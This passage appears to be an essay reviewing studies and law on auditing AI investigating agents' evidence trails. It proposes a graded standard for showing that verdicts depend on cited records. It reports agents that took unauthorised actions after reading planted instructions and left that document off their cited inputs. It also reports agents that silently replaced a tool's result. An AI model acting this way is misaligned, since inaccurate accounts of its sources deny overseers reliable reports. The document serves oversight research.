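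They took 64 actions from saved runs of agents working for a simulated bank. The agents had been told to list the inputs behind each action, using short labels. In one case, the agent opened a bill, sent money to the account number on it, and gave "in-3" as its basis. A separate table records that "in-3" means the bill. Yun and colleagues gave the logs to two language models, with or without this table, and asked which of the records containing the account number the agent had cited. The correct answer is

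J = H ∩ {m(b) : b in B},

where H is the set of earlier records that contain the number, B is the agent's list of labels, and m is the table that turns a label into a record. Without the table, a reader can see that the bill contains the number but not that the agent cited the bill. The justified answer is then that the evidence is insufficient.

The table was necessary in 28 of the 64 cases.

| Reader | Table supplied? | Supported answer | Unsupported but correct | Unsupported and wrong | Other |
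|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0 | 22 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 0 | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 21 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

("Other" means a justified refusal to answer in the rows without the table, and a different kind of error in the rows with it.)

Without the table, Sonnet found every record that contained the value in all 64 cases, so it read the logs well. It still presented a guess as a finding in 26 of the 28 cases. An evaluation that checked only whether answers were correct would have missed most of the problem. With the table, Sonnet's correct answers rose from 46 to 49 of 64, while the answers its evidence justified rose from 26 to 49. Asking a second model wouldn't have helped much either, because in 11 cases both models made the same correct guess.

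A short program that matched text and looked up labels gave the justified answer in all 64 cases, with and without the table, so an organisation has no reason to use a language model for questions this mechanical.

Binding has a limit, because the agent writes the list of inputs and a table of labels can't supply a source that the agent didn't list. In separate runs, the team planted instructions in documents that the agents would read. In four of these runs an agent took an unauthorised action, and each time it left the document with the planted text off its list for that action.

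### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

A report can also quote a real record but misdescribe it. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers that AI research agents had written about their own experiments. Human annotators labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers. About four in five of the numbers without proper support were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A check that only searched the files for each number would have accepted 87 to 95% of these. An agent writing a security report could make the same mistake by attributing one user's count of failed logins to another user.

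Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that checks where a number came from.

1. It finds every entry in the agent's result files that rounds to the reported number.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the words attached to each entry, such as the name of a measurement, and keeps the best match.
3. It repeats this with up to ten decoys, which are the same number with its last digits slightly changed.
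4. It certifies the number only if the match is good enough and better than every decoy's.

If the real number matched no better than ten decoys, it would come first by luck about one time in eleven. In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 matched an entry labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits", and the program certified it. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That number appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the program didn't certify it. The annotators agreed that the 0.1000 came from the wrong source.

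The program certified 23% of the numbers. Annotators could trace 78 of the 85 certified numbers in the labelled samples, or 92% (95% interval 84 to 97%). They could also trace 57% of the uncertified numbers in one sample and 72% in the other. Out of 100 numbers, the program would leave about 77 uncertified, and roughly 44 to 55 of those would be traceable. A failure to certify is a reason to have a person check the number, but it is very weak evidence of an error. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same excerpts, accepted more of the traceable numbers but also about three times as many misattributed ones.

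### What a verifier loses when steps are hidden

Reports usually leave out most of an investigation. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured how this affects language models that verify other agents' work. They started with judgements that a verifier had got right from the full record, then hid part of the record and asked again. Merging several steps into one turned 31.0% of these judgements into a wrong verdict or no verdict. Hiding the steps that an agent had delegated did so for 30.9%, and replacing earlier steps with a marker for 20.3%. (The marker contained no summary of those steps, so a good summary might do less harm.)

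Some of this loss is noise. Restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the lost judgements but lost 5.2% of those that had survived. The published rates imply that 7 to 8% of the originally correct judgements were wrong or missing after the restoration. Hiding the steps therefore accounts for about 23 of the 31 points, and about 12 of the 20 points for the marker.

How a judgement failed depended on the verifier's instructions. The table shows what happened to correct judgements after Sheshanarayana and Goli merged the steps.

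| Verifier's instructions | Became wrong | Became no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Judge directly | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| Identify the evidence and whether it is sufficient, then judge | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| The same, followed by a second audit of the evidence | 9.4% | 39.9% |

Sheshanarayana and Goli count both columns as failures, which makes the direct verifier look the most robust. But declining to judge may be the right response when the decisive step is hidden, and Yun and colleagues gave credit for it. The careful verifiers gave fewer wrong verdicts, though the groups of originally correct judgements differed somewhat between verifiers. An analyst deciding whether to close an alert is far safer with "insufficient evidence" than with a wrong "benign".

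A list of the agent's steps is a poor substitute for their full contents. In a smaller test on two models, restoring only the order and names of the actions and tools recovered 34 to 54% of the lost judgements, while restoring their full contents recovered 74 to 83%. Asking again with nothing restored recovered 22 to 33%. A workflow diagram that shows "searched the login records" may therefore add little to a bare verdict unless the analyst can open the query and its result.

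### Labels that say "verified"

An organisation might prefer a label stating that the agent checked its work. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* tested such labels on agents that solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that sometimes returned wrong values. A detector marked a run as verified if the agent repeated a calculation. It agreed with a human reviewer on 67 of 81 runs (83%), but the reviewer found real verification in only 6, so a detector that never marked a run as verified would have agreed on 75. The published counts imply that the detector marked 16 runs as verified, only 4 of them correctly. Most of its mistakes came from counting any repeated call as a check, even when the agent was stuck in a loop.

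The opposite error is more relevant to evidence trails. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, but the agent continued with 6, without mentioning the discrepancy or calculating again, and reached the correct final answer. Anyone reading the list of steps would assume that the answer came from the calculator. Across eight models, the agent replaced the calculator's result without saying so in 10 to 85% of the cases where the researchers could tell which value it used.

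Agents behaved very differently when they couldn't work out the answer themselves. In chemistry problems that required looking up molecular energies, they used the wrong value in 681 of 702 decidable cases. Security logs are more like those energies than like 2 × 3, so an agent may rely heavily on a log entry and have no way of noticing that it is wrong.

The study recommends recording, with every automatic label, the evidence for it, whether the detector's question applied to that run, whether a limit cut the run short, and any human corrections. These details let a reader check the label against the record and overrule it.

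### What four practitioners asked for

In a study by Park and colleagues, student auditors submitted most of an AI helper's draft reports unchanged. The team also interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems in online retail, who tried the auditing tool and reviewed the students' records.

They wanted to know what the audit had covered as well as what it had found. One asked who had taken part and what behaviour the broad label "safety" included. They wanted to see how each finding had come about, and one asked whether she could replay a successful attack after a fix "to reproduce the same conditions". They also wanted to evaluate the auditing agents, for example by checking when the attack suggestions had last been updated.

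Park and colleagues conclude that a record should preserve the goal of the test, the sequence of prompts, the context and the grounds for the judgement. It should also show which parts an agent wrote, what the human changed, and which version of each system was running. Versions matter because a fall in reported failures could come from a better chatbot or a worse detector.

Four people from one industry can't establish what practitioners in general need, and security analysts have less time per case than they do. None of the reported requests was for a test of dependence, although such a test mostly requires replaying a case under controlled conditions.

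### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 12, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires these systems to allow "the automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system goes on sale and while it is in use. The Act lists the minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These logs must include the period of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The contents list of *prEN 18229-1* (2026), a draft European standard on logging, follows the same categories.

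Article 13, on transparency, requires a system's operation to be clear enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. In the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, Article 14, on human oversight, requires the people overseeing a system to be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor its operation, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and "correctly interpret" its output.

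None of these articles requires proof that the verdict depended on the reported evidence. An agent could log every query, ignore every result and still satisfy Article 12. On a reasonable reading of Article 14, an analyst who mistakes an unused record for the reason behind a verdict hasn't correctly interpreted the output, but the article doesn't prescribe any test that would reveal the mistake.

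These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The stand-alone uses include employment, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review). Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

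Many investigating agents will probably never fall under these rules. Annex III's credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, and triaging alerts at an ordinary company isn't one of the listed uses. For the systems that the EU's AI Office supervises directly, the regulation lets it order operators to provide access and explanations and to retain data. Someone with that access could remove evidence and rerun the agent, though the regulation doesn't require anyone to do so.

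### The proposed US rule on AI evidence

In US federal courts, an expert witness's testimony must meet the reliability standards of Rule 702. It isn't clear that these standards apply when a party presents a machine's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would apply them in that case too.

The rule isn't in force. The committee that drafted it held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). On 17 May its chair, Furman, wrote in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the committee had revised the text but was not yet recommending action. The parent committee sent the rule back for further study in June, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In August, LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert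 Witnesses* (2026) reported that a small conference on the draft was planned for the autumn.

The revised text covers "artificial intelligence" evidence because many commenters had found the earlier term, "machine-generated", too broad. A party offering AI output without an expert would have to show that the output helps the court, "is based on sufficient facts or data", and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

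The words "based on" come closer to requiring that the verdict depend on the evidence than anything in the EU articles above. If an agent would have returned "malicious" without any of the logs, an opponent could argue that the verdict was not based on them. But the rule contains no such test, and a court could read the phrase as requiring only that sufficient data existed and went into the system. Material in an agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) suggests that courts might also consider whether opponents had enough access for adversarial scrutiny, and whether anyone had validated the process in similar circumstances. An opponent with enough access could run the agent without the logs to see whether it still returned "malicious".

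### A graded standard

Each of the studies and legal texts covers only part of what a reader needs. The following scale combines those parts, ordered roughly from least to most resource-intensive.

| Grade | Test that establishes it | Main cost | Uses that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The query ran and returned this | A program compares each finding with the tool's own log | Storage | Every report |
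| 2. The record supports the claim | A program checks exact values and a person judges the rest | Minutes of an analyst's time | Any verdict that a person approves |
| 3. The report states what the agent did not search | A program compares the queries with a list of available sources | An up-to-date list, and extra queries | Any "benign" verdict |
| 4. The verdict changes when the evidence is changed | Reruns with evidence altered, and reruns with nothing altered | Hundreds of reruns, repeated whenever the agent changes | Closing alerts without human review |
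| 5. Another party can repeat it | An outsider reruns the case from preserved data | Long-term storage and access to the same model | Court cases, regulation and disputes |

For grade 1, the tools rather than the model must write the log, because a model can report a query it never ran. The log should keep the full result of each query and the table that links each label in the report to its record. The ledgers in AIDA and SafeActBench already tie findings to tool calls in this way.

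Grade 2 takes judgement. A program can confirm that a ticket names the right server, but an analyst may have to decide whether a scheduled backup explains the amount of data transferred. The analyst should see the records before the verdict, because fact-checkers who saw a wrong verdict often followed it.

Grade 3 matters most for dismissals. The report should list the sources, machines and hours the agent left out, and distinguish searches that failed from searches that ran and found nothing. An empty result also needs a check that the query could have found something. The simplest check is to run the same query on a period known to contain a matching record. If that search is also empty, the query is faulty. The list can't include activity the organisation never logged, so a report can meet this grade and still miss the attack.

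Grade 4 takes too much work to apply to every alert. Twenty runs in each of three conditions make 60 investigations, or 1,500 tool calls at CLUE's average of 25. Testing the agent on a sample of alerts takes less work. Suppose a team reruns each of 200 past alerts twice, once unaltered and once with the decisive evidence changed. If 10% of verdicts change in the unaltered reruns and 30% in the others, the difference of 20 percentage points has a standard error of about 4 points. Google's agent takes 60 seconds on average, so at that speed the 400 reruns would take less than seven hours one after another. Preparing them would probably take longer, because someone has to preserve the logs as they stood and find every copy of each decisive fact. The sample should include real attacks, and harmless cases altered to look like attacks, because "benign" may be the agent's default verdict.

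Rare events are harder to test. Yun and colleagues tried removing the source behind an unauthorised action, but found only one suitable case. The action didn't recur in two unaltered reruns or in two with the source removed, so the reruns couldn't show whether the source had caused it.

Grade 5 should mean that an outsider who reruns the agent gets similar shares of each verdict, with and without the evidence. It can't require the same text, or even always the same verdict, because a model's answers can vary even at its least random setting. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, one model answered 516 questions twice at that setting and was right both times or wrong both times on 99.0% of them. Another answered 432 questions twice and did so on 92.1%. The outsider needs the preserved data, the instructions and the exact model version, which a commercial provider may have withdrawn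 by the time a case reaches court.

A higher grade doesn't guarantee the lower ones. The agent that closes an alert because a machine's name contains "test" would pass grade 4 for that name and fail grade 2. A report should therefore state the result for each grade separately. For the invented download that a backup ticket explains, it might read as follows:

- **Query:** ticket system, 09:14, full result attached.
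- **Support:** the ticket names this server and this night. An analyst confirmed it.
- **Not searched:** the owner of the destination address. The laptop's own log was unavailable.
- **Dependence:** in last month's sample of 200 alerts, changing the decisive evidence changed 58% of verdicts, against 7% in unaltered reruns.
- **Repetition:** logs and model version preserved until June. No outside rerun yet.

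The dependence line describes the agent's average behavior, while the first three lines describe this alert. The report must make this difference clear, because a good average doesn't show that the agent used this particular ticket to reach its verdict.

### Whether support is enough

There is a good argument for stopping at grade 3. An analyst deciding about one download wants to know whether it was harmless. If the analyst has checked that the ticket explains the download and that no important source is missing, the analyst can close the alert without trusting the agent. It doesn't matter whether the agent read the ticket carefully or guessed first and found the ticket afterwards. We judge a mathematical proof in the same way, by whether its steps hold and not by how the mathematician thought of it.

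I think this argument is right about any case that someone has checked. But organisations buy these agents so that people can check fewer cases, and trust in an unchecked verdict needs another basis.

 

Spot checks are a weak basis for that trust, because an agent that closes every alert will usually pass them. If 5 of a month's 1,000 alerts are attacks, an analyst who checks 50 closed alerts at random has about a 77% chance of finding no attacks. A grade 4 test would expose this quickly, because the agent would still answer "benign" after someone altered the records to show an attack.

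Planting known attacks and counting the misses would also expose this agent, and every organisation should do it. But an agent can pass that test by using a shortcut, such as the two rule numbers that identify nearly all the attacks in ALERT-BENCH. Its results would be excellent until an attack triggered a different rule. Changing one record at a time shows whether the agent responds to the logs or to the shortcut.

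Showing that a verdict depends on the evidence isn't enough to justify trusting it either. The intensive-care model that Zeng and Zhang tested responded to new measurements in the right direction and by sensible amounts, yet it barely beat chance at predicting who would need a ventilator. An agent may also use its evidence well on familiar alerts but badly on a new kind of attack. Justifying the closure of alerts without review therefore requires both a low false-negative rate on realistic attacks and evidence that the verdicts depend on the right records. If an analyst checks every verdict, the first three grades are enough.
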